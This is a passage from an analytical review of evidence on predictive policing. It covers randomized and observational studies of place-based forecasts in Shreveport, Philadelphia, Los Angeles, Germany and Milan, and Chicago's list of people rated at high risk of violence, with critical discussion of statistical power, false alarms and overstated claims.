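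The poor results in the final months are also hard to interpret. In November and December, the comparison districts stepped up their operations to prevent thefts of holiday presents, using overtime from a citywide pool that the forecast districts could not access.

Even if the early fall in crime was real, the forecast may not have caused it. All three districts had the same kind of forecast, but they patrolled differently. In the two districts where crime fell, four officers in two cars patrolled without answering routine calls, under a sergeant assigned to the operation. They politely asked the people they stopped about burglaries, and questioned neighbors after a crime. In the third district, officers patrolled alone and also had to answer calls. When RAND's researchers rode along with officers in one of the successful districts, the officers looked at a new map and said they already knew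 where the hot spots were. They thought the patrols were valuable, along with the better information that came from them.

RAND's evaluators also found that the forecast districts spent 6 to 10 percent less on special operations than the comparison districts, or about $13,000 to $20,000. Officers in the forecast districts worked 5,233 hours on these operations, against 5,999 in the comparison districts. The program had trouble finding volunteers, so at least some of the difference came from unfilled shifts. The lower spending counts as a saving only if the forecast districts would otherwise have spent as much as the comparison districts, and the evaluators had no records from before the trial to test that. The analysts built every map by hand and told RAND that they could not keep doing so for more than about six months.

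### Philadelphia: what should officers do with a forecast?

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assumed that forecasting software was better than guessing and asked what officers should do with its maps. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the software, HunchLab, which came from the Philadelphia company Azavea. Azavea sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, which renamed it ShotSpotter Missions.

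HunchLab's model uses far more information than PredPol's. Besides past crime over periods from three days to a year, it uses the distance to schools, bus stops and hospitals, the day of the week, and census measures such as median income, rent and the share of vacant houses. It feeds these into several hundred decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it, to calculate the expected number of crimes in each 500-by-500-foot box. The log files were no longer available after the sale, so it is unknown how much each input mattered in Philadelphia.

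The experiment limited the software in two ways. The software had to pick exactly three boxes per district per shift, even in a quiet district, and it added a little randomness to its choices because officers in another city had complained of boredom when it kept sending them to the same place.

Twenty police districts took part, in groups of four with similar crime and demographics. Within each group, chance gave one district to each of four conditions:

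- Officers in "awareness" districts heard about the three boxes at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- In "marked car" districts, one police car, usually with two uniformed officers, did almost nothing but patrol the boxes.
- The "unmarked car" districts had the same arrangement with an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.
- The comparison districts carried on as usual.

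The property crime phase began in June 2015 and ran for three months, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day. After a break that included a visit by Pope Francis, the researchers randomized the districts again and ran a violent crime phase from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

The researchers had planned to count crimes only in the three target boxes. After riding along on 101 shifts, they saw that a car can't stay inside a block of one-way streets, so they added the boxes around each target. This wider area covered about 7 percent of a district. Even so, at least half of the cars they observed spent only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift inside it.

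The model's estimate of property crime in these areas was 31 percent lower in the marked car districts than in the comparison districts. The 95 percent interval runs from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more, so the data don't show whether the cars reduced or increased crime. The 60 percent gap mentioned earlier is for the three boxes alone. Ratcliffe and colleagues report a two-tailed p-value of 0.21 for the 31 percent estimate. That looks like a mistake, because an estimate 0.78 standard deviations from zero gives about 0.21 in a one-tailed test and about 0.4 in a two-tailed one.

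The other conditions showed no benefit. Compared with the comparison districts, property crime was 11 percent higher where officers only knew about the boxes and 13 percent higher where they patrolled in unmarked cars, though both differences could be due to chance. Officers suspected that residents had learned to recognize the unmarked cars, since the same few models kept driving around the same few streets.

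In the violent crime phase, the counts were 56 percent higher in awareness districts, 24 percent higher with marked cars and 4 percent higher with unmarked ones. The comparison areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months, so a few more or fewer robberies would change these percentages a lot.

There are reasons to take the marked car result somewhat seriously. Deterrence theory predicts that visible police reduce crime, and the benefit seemed to last after the cars left. In the eight hours after each shift, the share of district-weeks with a property crime was 40 percent lower than expected, though this difference was also not statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews in which Summers and Rossmo asked more than 130 offenders how they would react to seeing two police cars pass in a short time. About 23 percent said they would give up for the day, but 63 percent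 said they would go somewhere else or come back later, which is less encouraging for a program that patrols three blocks.

The researchers call the property crime result "among the first positive robust empirical findings" on a tactic tied to predictive policing. That description is generous for an estimate with such a wide interval. Taylor and Ratcliffe later suggested that the marked cars had reduced property crime across whole districts. In their plots of weekly counts for each group of five districts, only the marked car group fell below its expected range during the trial.

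The reduction in the patrolled areas is too small to explain the dip, though. Those areas held only about 14 percent of a district's property crime during the shift, so cutting it by 31 percent removes about 4 percent of the shift's total, which would barely show on a chart of weekly district counts. The dip also began before the trial did, which Taylor and Ratcliffe attribute partly to their smoothing method. If something else was pushing crime down in those five districts that summer, it would also have made the marked cars look more effective in the main result.

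Even if the gain were real, it would be modest. The comparison areas had 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31 percent fall is about 21 crimes. Five cars working eight hours a day for 90 days total 3,600 car-hours, or roughly 170 for each crime prevented. The department paid nothing extra because it took the cars and officers from other duties, but the researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed the response to calls elsewhere.

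### How many crimes does a trial need?

In all three trials, a real effect was hard to distinguish from chance, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a program reduces crime by a worthwhile 10 percent. If the comparison group has N crimes, the program group has 0.9N, a difference of 0.1N.

A count of crimes varies by chance by about its own square root. The gap between two counts varies by the square root of their sum, which here is √(1.9N), or about 1.38√N. To have an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result, the gap has to be about 2.8 times as large as that variation. So:

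0.1N = 2.8 × 1.38√N

This gives √N ≈ 38.6, and N ≈ 1,500 crimes in each group.

The Philadelphia comparison areas had 68 crimes. At that rate the researchers would have needed more than five years of patrols to record 1,500 crimes, and with 68 they could expect to detect only a fall of 43 percent or more. Both figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the two groups would have had identical crime rates without the program. Real districts differ, and five per group are too few to average out those differences.

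In the Shreveport trial, each of the two groups had about 900 crimes, which by the same calculation should have been enough to detect a fall of about 13 percent. RAND's threshold was higher, at 30 percent, because it accounted for how much crime actually varied from month to month.

Taylor and Ratcliffe examined whether a different design would have given the Philadelphia experiment enough statistical power. For each of four hypothetical versions, they estimated the chance of detecting a 60 percent fall in the share of days with a property crime in the forecast boxes, first with a standard formula and then with a simulation based on the trial's daily data.

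| Version of the Philadelphia trial | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As it ran | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked car districts and 5 comparison districts | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts, as if the city were the size of London | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas 5 times larger | 36% | over 99% |
| Patrol areas 10 times larger | 63% | over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times larger | 85% | over 99% |

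Running the trial for longer would make its results almost no more precise, because the researchers randomized districts rather than days. If crime happens to be low this year in one of the marked car districts, it will mostly stay low there for another three months, and the researchers will still be comparing only five districts with five others.

Larger patrol areas solve the problem in theory because they contain more crime. But the calculation assumes that crime is as frequent in the added blocks as in the three that the software ranked highest, and that one car deters offenders as well in 45 blocks as in three. Taylor and Ratcliffe admit that neither is likely, although their simulations suggest that a much weaker effect would still be detectable. They also warn that larger areas would put more residents under police scrutiny. A forecast that covers 45 blocks also differs much less from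 an ordinary map of hot spots.

The Los Angeles design suggests a better solution than their four. Officers there switched between the two maps from day to day, so each division was compared with itself and differences between divisions did not affect the comparison. With around 2,000 crimes under each map, that trial could have detected a gap of about 9 percent between software and analyst.

The slopes imply a gap of 4 percent, and detecting it would take about 9,600 crimes on each side, nearly five times as much data. Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three of the department's 21 divisions, mostly one or two at a time. If all 21 had randomized each day in the same way, they would have collected enough crimes in about four months. Speakers at the 2024 National Academies workshop were still calling for more randomized trials of place-based forecasts.

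### What the three trials support together

The table sets the results side by side. The intervals for Los Angeles and Shreveport come from the arithmetic above.

| Trial | Compared with | Crimes in comparison group | Property crime with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Analyst's map, same officers | about 2,070 | 1% lower (7% lower to 5% higher) |
| Shreveport | Overtime patrol from an ordinary crime map | about 900 | 4% lower (34% lower to 25% higher) |
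| Philadelphia, marked cars | Routine policing | 68 | 31% lower (73% lower to 78% higher) |

All three estimates suggest a reduction in crime, but each interval includes the possibility of no effect. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the Los Angeles and Shreveport trials test whether a forecast chooses better places than people do, while the Philadelphia trial comes closer to testing whether extra patrol works.

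Nearly all the evidence on whether forecasts pick better places to patrol comes from the Los Angeles trial. Its data make it unlikely that the software cut crime by more than about 7 percent beyond what the analysts' maps achieved. Officers there had only spare minutes for these patrols, as they do in most departments. Better maps might matter more with more patrol time, but nobody has tested that.

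The Philadelphia districts where officers only heard about the boxes at roll call come closest to testing the forecast without extra patrol, and they showed no benefit. Crime did seem to fall in Philadelphia's marked car districts and, for a few months, in two Shreveport districts. Officers there had time set aside for the job and did not have to answer routine calls from elsewhere. These conditions may be what matters, but the data are too weak to make this more than a reasonable guess.

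The best argument for the software from these trials is that it saves analysts' time. In Los Angeles, each analyst spent an hour and a half to two hours a day studying crime reports and placing boxes on a map, and the model did as well without an analyst. For a division that makes a new map every day, that is roughly 550 to 700 hours of skilled work a year that could go to something else. A department could reasonably pay for the software if it costs less than the hours it saves, but it would have no grounds in these trials for telling the public that the software will reduce crime.

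## What do the studies of place forecasts without random assignment add?

Most of the figures that chiefs, companies and reporters have quoted for predictive policing come from comparisons without random assignment. Many of these comparisons are very weak evidence. A few are stronger than they sound, and one from Milan is more convincing than any of the three American trials, although it concerns solving robberies rather than preventing crime.

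### Crime fell after the software arrived

In 2011, police in Santa Cruz, California, used PredPol citywide for six months, and crime seemed to fall. *Time* magazine named the software one of the year's 50 best inventions. Mastrobuoni (2019) points out in *Crime is Terribly Revealing* that the test began without a control group, had no independent evaluator and could not rule out that crime had moved elsewhere. The city had also adopted the software after an unprecedented crime wave, so crime would probably have fallen anyway.

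Comparing an area with its surroundings does not help much if the area is small. In one ward of Greater Manchester that tried predictive policing, burglary fell by 26 percent, against 9 percent across the city. If the ward had 100 burglaries the year before, a 9 percent fall would have left 91, and the actual fall left 74. Two yearly counts of that size typically differ by about 13 through chance alone, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

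A general fall in crime can make a new program look more effective than it is. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) reports that German police recorded 167,136 home burglaries in 2015 and 116,540 in 2017, a fall of 30 percent. Burglary fell in every German state and in much of Europe. A force that bought forecasting software in 2015 could have reported great success two years later even if the software had prevented no burglaries.

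Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision systems, notes that the three Swiss cantons using the burglary software Precobs were far from the best performers on burglary. But the cantons with the worst burglary problems may have been the most eager to buy it.

### Chicago's district centers

Homicides in Chicago rose by almost 60 percent in 2016, according to *Developing and Evaluating Chicago's Strategic Decision Support Centers* (Kapustin, Heaton and colleagues, 2018). The police responded by opening small intelligence centers in some of the most violent districts, where officers and analysts used cameras, gunshot sensors, forecasting software and risk scores for individuals.

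The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US Department of Justice agency that advised the city, credits the centers with 33 percent fewer shootings in the two pilot districts. RAND's estimates for the same program are much lower. Its expected reductions for ten types of crime range from 4.1 percent for battery to 14.8 percent for robbery, according to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019).

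Even RAND's figures could be too high, because the first centers went to districts that had just been through an exceptionally violent year. Comparing trends with other districts can reduce this problem, but only if crime in both groups would have followed the same trend without the centers.

If the centers did reduce crime, nobody knows how much of the reduction came from the forecasts. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, in *Strategic Decision Support Centers*, describes the main aim as better management, giving commanders tools and routines for using their officers well. Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, compared changes in districts with and without centers and found that the share of crimes solved rose by 5 percent for violent crime and 12 percent for property crime. Camera footage can identify who committed a burglary, while a map of high-risk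 boxes does little to help, so at least some of the benefit probably came from other parts of the package.

### When the boxes move

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of sending officers to places an algorithm selects. Jabri collected records of PredPol's boxes, crimes and arrests in a large urban jurisdiction. The software picks boxes because they have a lot of crime, so simply comparing them with other boxes would make it look as if patrols caused crime.

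Jabri got around this by using a change in the software's settings. Plausibly Exogenous, a newsletter about research designs, explains in *Algorithmic Policing* (2021) that the software at first used only aggravated assault, robbery, shots fired, car theft and theft from cars. The police then added residential and commercial burglary. A hypothetical street with few car thefts but regular break-ins would have ranked low before the change and received no directed patrols. Afterwards it could rank near the top, even though nothing on the street had changed.

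Jabri compared places with similar predicted risk but different amounts of police presence and found that the patrols the algorithm directed reduced serious property crime.

If the police added burglary to the software because burglary had recently jumped in certain neighborhoods, a later fall there may only be a return to normal. Jabri compared risky places that got patrols with similar places that did not, which is good evidence that patrols work in the places the software picks. The more important limit here is that this comparison doesn't test whether an analyst could have picked equally good places.

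### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested the Precobs software twice in the police districts of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. The first pilot, in the winter of 2015 to 2016, had no random assignment, and its evaluators were unsure whether the software had helped. They randomized the alerts in the second pilot, so it belongs with the randomized trials. English-language reviews have missed it.

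Precobs responds to individual burglaries instead of ranking every box in a city. After a burglary, it checks whether the stolen goods, the method of entry and the location suggest that the burglar will return. If so, an operator can send out an alert, and officers patrol within 500 meters of the break-in for seven days.

In the second pilot, a web application randomly sent or withheld each alert. GPS data from patrol cars showed that police spent about 100 to 125 percent more time than usual in areas where the application sent an alert. They also spent more time around burglaries where it withheld the alert, since police respond to burglaries anyway, but the increase was smaller.

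The experiment covered 169 alerts. Alerts that were not sent out were followed by 0.42 further burglaries on average. In Gerstner and Dohse's simplest model, the number was about 30 percent lower when the alert went out. Their p-value of 0.311 implies a 95 percent interval from about 65 percent fewer burglaries to 40 percent more, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Gerstner and Dohse's headline estimate is larger, at 0.29 fewer burglaries per alert, and is statistically significant. It comes from a model that controls for several variables, including the distance to the nearest highway junction and the increase in police time around the burglary. Controlling for police time is a problem because alerts are supposed to prevent burglaries by bringing more police, so the model no longer measures an alert's full effect. Gerstner and Dohse also say that they tried various models on a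 small and uneven sample, and that some were more robust than others.

The results also differed by type of alert. Among alerts the software generated, 82 percent of the live ones had no follow-on burglary, compared with 67 percent of the silent ones. Among alerts operators added by hand, the live ones did worse, at 73 percent compared with 84 percent for the silent ones. Neither difference between live and silent alerts was significant.

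Officers in Stuttgart spent an average of 79 hours on each alert. Even by the favorable estimate of 0.29 burglaries prevented per alert, the police used roughly 270 hours to prevent one burglary.

### Serial robbers in Milan

Milan's KeyCrime software predicts where and when a particular group of robbers will strike next. Mario Venturi, a police officer, wrote it after noticing that the same people kept robbing businesses in the same way. The Polizia, one of the city's two main police forces, began using it in January 2008.

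After each robbery of a shop, bank or other business, a team of four officers collected camera footage and interviewed the victim, usually the next day. They used the software to link the robbery to earlier ones involving the same people or vehicle. Patrols then received a report with photographs and the likely targets, day and time of the next robbery.

Such forecasts are possible because robbers tend to repeat their patterns. Mastrobuoni found that 70 percent of repeat robberies hit the type of business that the group had robbed most often, and 34 percent took place in its usual part of the city. More than half happened within a week of the group's previous robbery.

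The other force, the Carabinieri, had similar cars, weapons and staffing but no access to KeyCrime until 2010. The Polizia covered two of Milan's three sectors and the Carabinieri covered the third, and the forces switched sectors about every six hours. Which force dealt with a robbery therefore depended mostly on when and where it happened. Mastrobuoni found no sign that robbers timed their crimes to avoid the Polizia.

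KeyCrime cannot predict a group's first robbery because it has no earlier robberies by that group to analyze. If the software helps the Polizia solve more robberies, the two forces should solve similar shares of first robberies, and the Polizia should solve a larger share of later ones. The table counts a robbery as solved if police made an arrest before the group's next robbery.

| Robberies in 2008 and 2009 | Carabinieri | Polizia |
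|---|---|---|
| First by a group | 21 of 161 solved (13%) | 62 of 420 solved (15%) |
| Second or later | 9 of 161 solved (6%) | 77 of 513 solved (15%) |

The gap was about 2 percentage points for first robberies and 9 for later ones, so Mastrobuoni attributes roughly 8 points to the software. That estimate is imprecise because the Carabinieri solved only nine later robberies. The Polizia also collected the data and decided which robberies were linked.

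Two further comparisons make chance or bookkeeping an unlikely explanation for the result. When a group committed two robberies in one day, the Polizia had not updated the forecast before the second, and they did no better than the Carabinieri. When the next robbery came on a later day, the Polizia's success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than for same-day robberies, while the Carabinieri's barely changed. After prosecutors made the Polizia share their reports in 2010, the gap between the forces nearly disappeared.

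This is strong evidence that KeyCrime helped police catch robbers. How many robberies it prevented is much less certain, because Mastrobuoni calculated that number from the arrest rates. If police solve a share c of robberies, a group that carries on until it is caught will commit about 1/c robberies. At the Carabinieri's rate of 5.6 percent that is 17.8 robberies, and adding 10 percentage points lowers it to 6.4. Across about 85 groups a year, the difference comes to 935 robberies and about €2.5 million in stolen money, for a team that cost less than €100,000 a year.

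The records suggest that groups did not carry on that long. There were 904 first robberies between 2008 and mid-2011, and about 30 percent of the groups responsible robbed again. Those groups committed 1,263 later robberies, or fewer than five each. With about one later robbery in eight solved, the formula predicts eight each. Either some groups stopped without being caught or the police missed links between some robberies. If groups often stopped on their own, the software prevented fewer robberies than the calculation implies.

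Bank robberies in Milan fell from about 1.4 a month per 100,000 residents to 0.5 between 2008 and 2011, while other types of crime showed no such reversal. Mastrobuoni estimates a larger effect, a reduction of nearly 1.5, but this assumes that the rise in the years before 2008 would otherwise have continued. VICE News, in *The Milan police have a high-tech solution to catch robbers*, reports that robberies have fallen 51 percent since the software arrived, but it gives no comparison.

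The study has an advantage over most others in this field because the Polizia did not get extra patrols along with the software, so the two forces differed in what they knew. But patrols knew what the robbers and their motorcycles looked like as well as where they might go, so the study cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the description. The method also needs victims who have seen the offender. On average, only about 13 groups were active in a month, few enough for four officers to follow closely. A city with thousands of burglaries and no witnesses could not easily copy the method.

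### What patrols achieve without a forecast

Concentrating police on hot spots reduces crime without any forecasting software. The Minneapolis experiment is evidence of this, and a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia found 23 percent fewer crimes at the patrolled hot spots, though it used more officers than most departments could spare. In Lowell, Massachusetts, Braga and Bond randomly chose half of 34 hot spots, where officers worked out responses to each place's problems. Calls for service there fell by 19.8 percent relative to the other half.

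Jabri's finding is expected given these results, since it compares places with and without directed patrols. The Baden-Württemberg alerts also brought extra police, and the Chicago centers changed too many things at once. None of these studies gave one group of officers a forecast and another a good map while keeping the amount of patrol the same. The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport came closest, and neither found a clear advantage for the forecast.

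Milan is the exception, and its forecasts used something a hot spots map does not contain, namely the habits of particular offenders.

### What the reviews counted

A review of the literature up to April 2017 found little evidence for the claimed benefits of predictive policing and none for the claimed harms. *Proactive Policing* concluded in 2018 that too few sound studies existed to judge either the software or the tactics used with it.

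The most thorough count so far is by Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*. They say that five of their six field studies showed some effect. The six are a very mixed group:

| City | How police chose the places | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowell | Emergency calls and local knowledge | Other hot spots, by random choice | Calls down 19.8% |
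| Indianapolis | Crime, drug overdoses and the cost of each | Ordinary crime hot spots | Less violent crime at the "social harm" spots |
| Philadelphia | Software forecast | Routine policing | Property crime down 31% with marked cars, not significant |
| Nashville | Crashes, crime and drunk driving | No control group | Fatal crashes down 15.9%, injury crashes down 30.8% |
| Cardiff | Hospital, police and population data | Other British cities | Hospital admissions for violence fell, and rose elsewhere |
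| Shreveport | Software forecast | Ordinary crime maps | No significant effect |

Only the Philadelphia and Shreveport studies clearly tested the kind of forecast that companies have sold to police, and neither found a significant reduction in crime. Lee and colleagues mistakenly describe the Philadelphia result as significant. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the reduction there amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes. The Lowell study was a hot spots trial, and the Nashville study was about road safety. The Indianapolis study offers some support for choosing places by more than crime counts.

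Press accounts of this review conflict partly because its authors have summarized it in two ways. The article says that the evidence is extremely limited and that "we cannot yet say" such programs are effective. At the workshop, Lee said the review had found evidence that predictive models can effectively reduce crime, but that this evidence was not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns. The article's summary is more reliable, given what the six studies tested.

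The review also left out some of the most relevant evidence. It covered only programs that combined several sources of data, which excluded the Los Angeles trial because PredPol used only crime records. It was limited to studies in English, so it could not have included the German experiment.

Among the studies that only tested algorithms on past data, 134 built a prediction model, and 130 of those reported favorable results. In the other four, extra data such as weather, hotel reviews or street images did not improve the forecasts, or improved them for only one type of crime. Lee and colleagues suspect that researchers seldom publish unfavorable results.

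## Do lists of high-risk people prevent violence?

Milan's KeyCrime helped police catch robbers whose victims had already seen them. Person-based predictive policing is more ambitious, because police single people out over violence that has not happened yet. The best-studied example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Saunders and colleagues, from the RAND team that evaluated the Shreveport trial, studied the first version of the list, which police issued in March 2013.

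### How Chicago chose 426 people

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, which estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It used only two kinds of links between people, both drawn from arrest records. If police arrest Adam and Ben together and somebody later kills Ben, Adam has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police have also arrested Carl with Adam, Carl has a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links of both kinds over the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

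The score did not depend on why police had arrested someone. For people with many links, the formula estimated odds of dying thousands of times those of the general public. The designers recognized that this was partly a product of the curve they had fitted, and they capped the score at "500+".

The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more, which should have produced at least 440 names. But a central police office reviewed the candidates and changed some of them based on its own intelligence. The final list had 426 people, who were not simply the 426 with the highest scores.

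About 96 percent of the people on the list were men and 77 percent were Black, and their average age at their last arrest was under 23. They averaged 19 prior arrests and 41 contact cards, which officers fill in after stopping or talking to someone.

### What did the police do with the names?

District commanders received the names and had to decide what to do with them. Headquarters suggested using the department's existing anti-gang programs, but officers did so for very few people on the list. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven districts, commanders sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact only if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five did some of both.

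The researchers also sat in on 48 presentations by commanders at Compstat meetings. In 33 of them nobody mentioned the list, and in six someone mentioned it without any discussion. In the other nine, senior officers gave some guidance, such as to find ways to detain people on the list for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses. The researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up on this guidance.

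One district used the list more deliberately. The commander or a deputy, along with someone from a nonprofit that helps former offenders, visited people on the list or their families and warned them they were in danger. Fewer than 5 percent of the people on the list lived in that district.

For most of the others, being on the list meant more contact with the police. They were 50 percent more likely than similar people off the list to have at least one contact card over the next year. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether this was a prevention strategy at all.

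### Did the list protect anyone?

Chicago would not allow random assignment to the list, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. They could do this because police chose people inconsistently, which left some people off the list who were much like people on it. Some districts had few people with very high scores and filled their lists with lower scorers, while the central office left out some high scorers elsewhere.

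Saunders and colleagues used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability p of being on the list from age, sex, race, criminal history, police contact and co-arrest links, then gave each person off the list a weight of p / (1 − p). Someone with a 50 percent probability counts fully, and someone with a 10 percent probability counts as a ninth of a person. The weighting reduced the pool of 17,754 people, all with at least one link to a homicide victim, to the equivalent of 273. This group closely resembled the people on the list, except that it had fewer second-degree links and lower risk scores (209 on average, against 269). The researchers adjusted for both differences in their regressions.

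The table compares the two groups over the following year. The intervals come from the standard errors that Saunders and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Odds for people on the list, relative to the matched group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |

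People on the list were about as likely to become victims as people in the matched group, but the intervals are wide enough that the list could have halved the risk or raised it by half. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study as rigorous and records the result as "No evidence of effect".

A more damaging finding from the study, which does not depend on matching, is that only three of the 405 people who died by homicide in Chicago in the year after the list came out were on it. Another 64 had a link to an earlier victim but were not on the list, 253 had a criminal record and no link, and 85 had no record at all. Even if the police had protected everyone on the list, the other 402 people would still have died, apart from any whose killers were on the list.

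The researchers also examined monthly homicides across the city since 2004, which averaged 38. Their model showed a drop of 3.9 a month when the list came out. To test whether the list had caused the drop, they reran the model with false starting dates. A start in October 2012 gave a drop of 4.2, and a start in February 2013 gave 6.3. Homicides were already falling, and the list did not make them fall faster.

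People on the list were about 47 times more likely to die by homicide than the average city resident. Saunders and colleagues give this ratio as 233, but their figure compares people on the list with residents who had no criminal record. The risk was still very high, but 423 of the 426 people on the list survived the year.

### Why did police arrest more of them for shootings?

The only significant difference in the table is in arrests for shootings, and the numbers are small. Police arrested nine people on the list for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group. The p-value is about 0.01, but the researchers tested five outcomes, and a standard correction for this would raise it to about 0.07.

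If the difference is real, one explanation is that detectives used the list to find suspects. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at the people on the list. This could raise arrests of those people a lot without any change in their behavior, because police in Chicago solve few shootings. In the early 2010s, under 10 percent of non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. If detectives normally solve one in ten shootings, but two in ten when they start with a list that includes the shooter, shooting arrests of people on the list will double even if those people commit no more shootings.

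Police Superintendent Eddie Johnson publicly denied in 2016 that the department used the list to target people for arrest, according to Chicago magazine.

The alternative is that the list made people more violent, as some earlier prevention programs seem to have done. Saunders and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. People who shoot others are often also victims, but the people on the list were no more likely to become victims. Commanders, who were usually frank about the program's problems, did not mention a surge in violence. The researchers also checked when the shootings happened, since the list could not have provoked a shooting that came before it. But they had shooting dates for only five of the nine arrests, too few to settle the matter. Four of those five shootings came after the list, a share similar to that in the unmatched pool.

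Even with matching, the extra arrests may reflect how the central office used police intelligence to choose people for the list. If it favored people whom officers already suspected of shootings, police would have arrested more of them even without the list. Matching can balance only what is in the files, and a detective's suspicion often isn't. The researchers found that the extra police contact explained almost none of the extra arrests, but this fits either explanation, since a detective can look up a name without ever stopping the person.

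Based on the police's own account, the most likely explanation is that they used the list for leads, and Saunders and colleagues lean towards this view. They suggest that the program may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. That would be a benefit, although they counted arrests, not convictions. It would also differ from the program's intended benefit, and it raises the question of whether police should treat people as suspects because a model rated them as likely victims.

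### From 426 names to 398,000

The police replied that the study was out of date. They told Chicago magazine that they were using version 5 of the model, which they called more than three times as accurate, and that every district now made home visits. Jessica Saunders answered that a better list would probably not change the findings, because the main problem was that officers had not known what to do with the list.

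The department had also announced in May 2016 that three out of four of that year's shooting victims and 80 percent of the people it had arrested over shootings were on the list. These figures would be remarkable for a list of just over a thousand names, as the magazine described it, but the list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* later obtained after a long dispute with the department had more than 398,000 entries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the newspaper's finding that the list included everyone Chicago police had arrested and fingerprinted since 2013.

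A list that long will include most victims whatever the scores are. In the year after the first version came out, 79 percent of Chicago's homicide victims had a criminal history. If the police counted everyone with a score, a list of people with arrest records would have given them about the same "three out of four." The claim would mean much more if it covered only people with high scores.

The newspaper also found that 20 of the 153 people with the highest risk scores had no arrest for guns or violence. Their high scores could be reasonable in a forecast of who will get hurt, since that risk depends partly on a person's friends. Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist whose research inspired the model, distanced himself from the police's use of the list because his work was about finding potential victims, while Superintendent Johnson was describing the people on it as "perpetrators or victims".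 Chicago has since abandoned the list.

### Why most people on such a list are false alarms

Forecasts of rare events produce mostly false alarms, even when the model is good. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million will kill someone next year, and a test correctly classifies 90 percent of them and 90 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 of the 100 future killers, but also 99,990 of the other 999,900 residents. Only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be a future killer.

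Real models are much less accurate than this. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a new model that identifies 6 killers per 100,000 people where the old one identified 1. A department could truthfully announce a 500 percent improvement. But police would have to put 100,000 people through a program to reach the six killers, and the other 99,994 would never have killed anyone. The researchers estimate that the new model would still miss nearly 99.5 percent of the city's killers.

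Forecasts are right more often when they cover a more common event. Only 3 of the 426 people on the 2013 list died by homicide, but 29 of them, or 7 percent, were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one within the year. The designers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a newer version of the list had been involved in gun violence over 18 months.

An unwanted job offer does little harm to someone flagged by mistake, but repeated police stops can do a lot. Saunders and colleagues likewise note that false alarms matter less when the response is inexpensive and benign, and can become a huge problem when it is invasive.

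### Predicting who will be shot

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police data to forecast who would be shot in the next 18 months. They proposed offering those people social services instead of police attention.

Another reason they forecast victims was that victims are much easier to count than shooters. Police solve so few shootings that a model trained on arrests partly learns whom the police tend to arrest, and nobody can check its forecasts against a complete list of shooters. Most victims go to hospital, and Illinois requires medical staff to report gunshot wounds to the police.

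The researchers used 1,411 facts about each person, covering demographics, past arrests, past victimization and the records of people involved in the same incidents. Their model used decision trees, as HunchLab's did. They trained it on data from earlier years and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, using only information available before that date. The test covered 327,181 people who had recently been arrested or reported at least two crimes against them.

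Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) became shooting victims, about 106 times the citywide rate. This is an impressive forecast of a rare event, but the other 417 did not become victims.

Most victims were also outside that group. Chicago had 4,244 shooting victims in the period, and a third of them had too little recent police contact to get a score. Of the 4,244 people with the highest scores, 486 (11.5 percent) were among the victims.

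The 2013 list relied entirely on links to other people, and the new study suggests this was a poor choice. Once the model had a person's own arrest history, information about the people around them added little. Without that history, the number of victims among the 4,244 people ranked highest fell from 486 to 432. As with place forecasts, simple methods did fairly well, and an ordinary regression using ten facts per person found 419 victims.

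Police records cover some groups much more fully than others, so Heller and colleagues checked whether the model exaggerated the risk for Black residents. On average it did not. The people it predicted would be victims had almost the same mix of race, sex and age as the actual victims. But a program that served the highest scorers would reach mostly young Black men and almost no women. Black men made up 71 percent of victims, and 78 percent of the Black male victims had a score, compared with half or fewer of the victims in other groups.

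The researchers value the harm from one gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. They argue that a program halving the risk for the top 500 would prevent about 41.5 injuries, worth roughly $95 million, so it would pay for itself at up to $190,900 a person. The calculation assumes that such a program exists.

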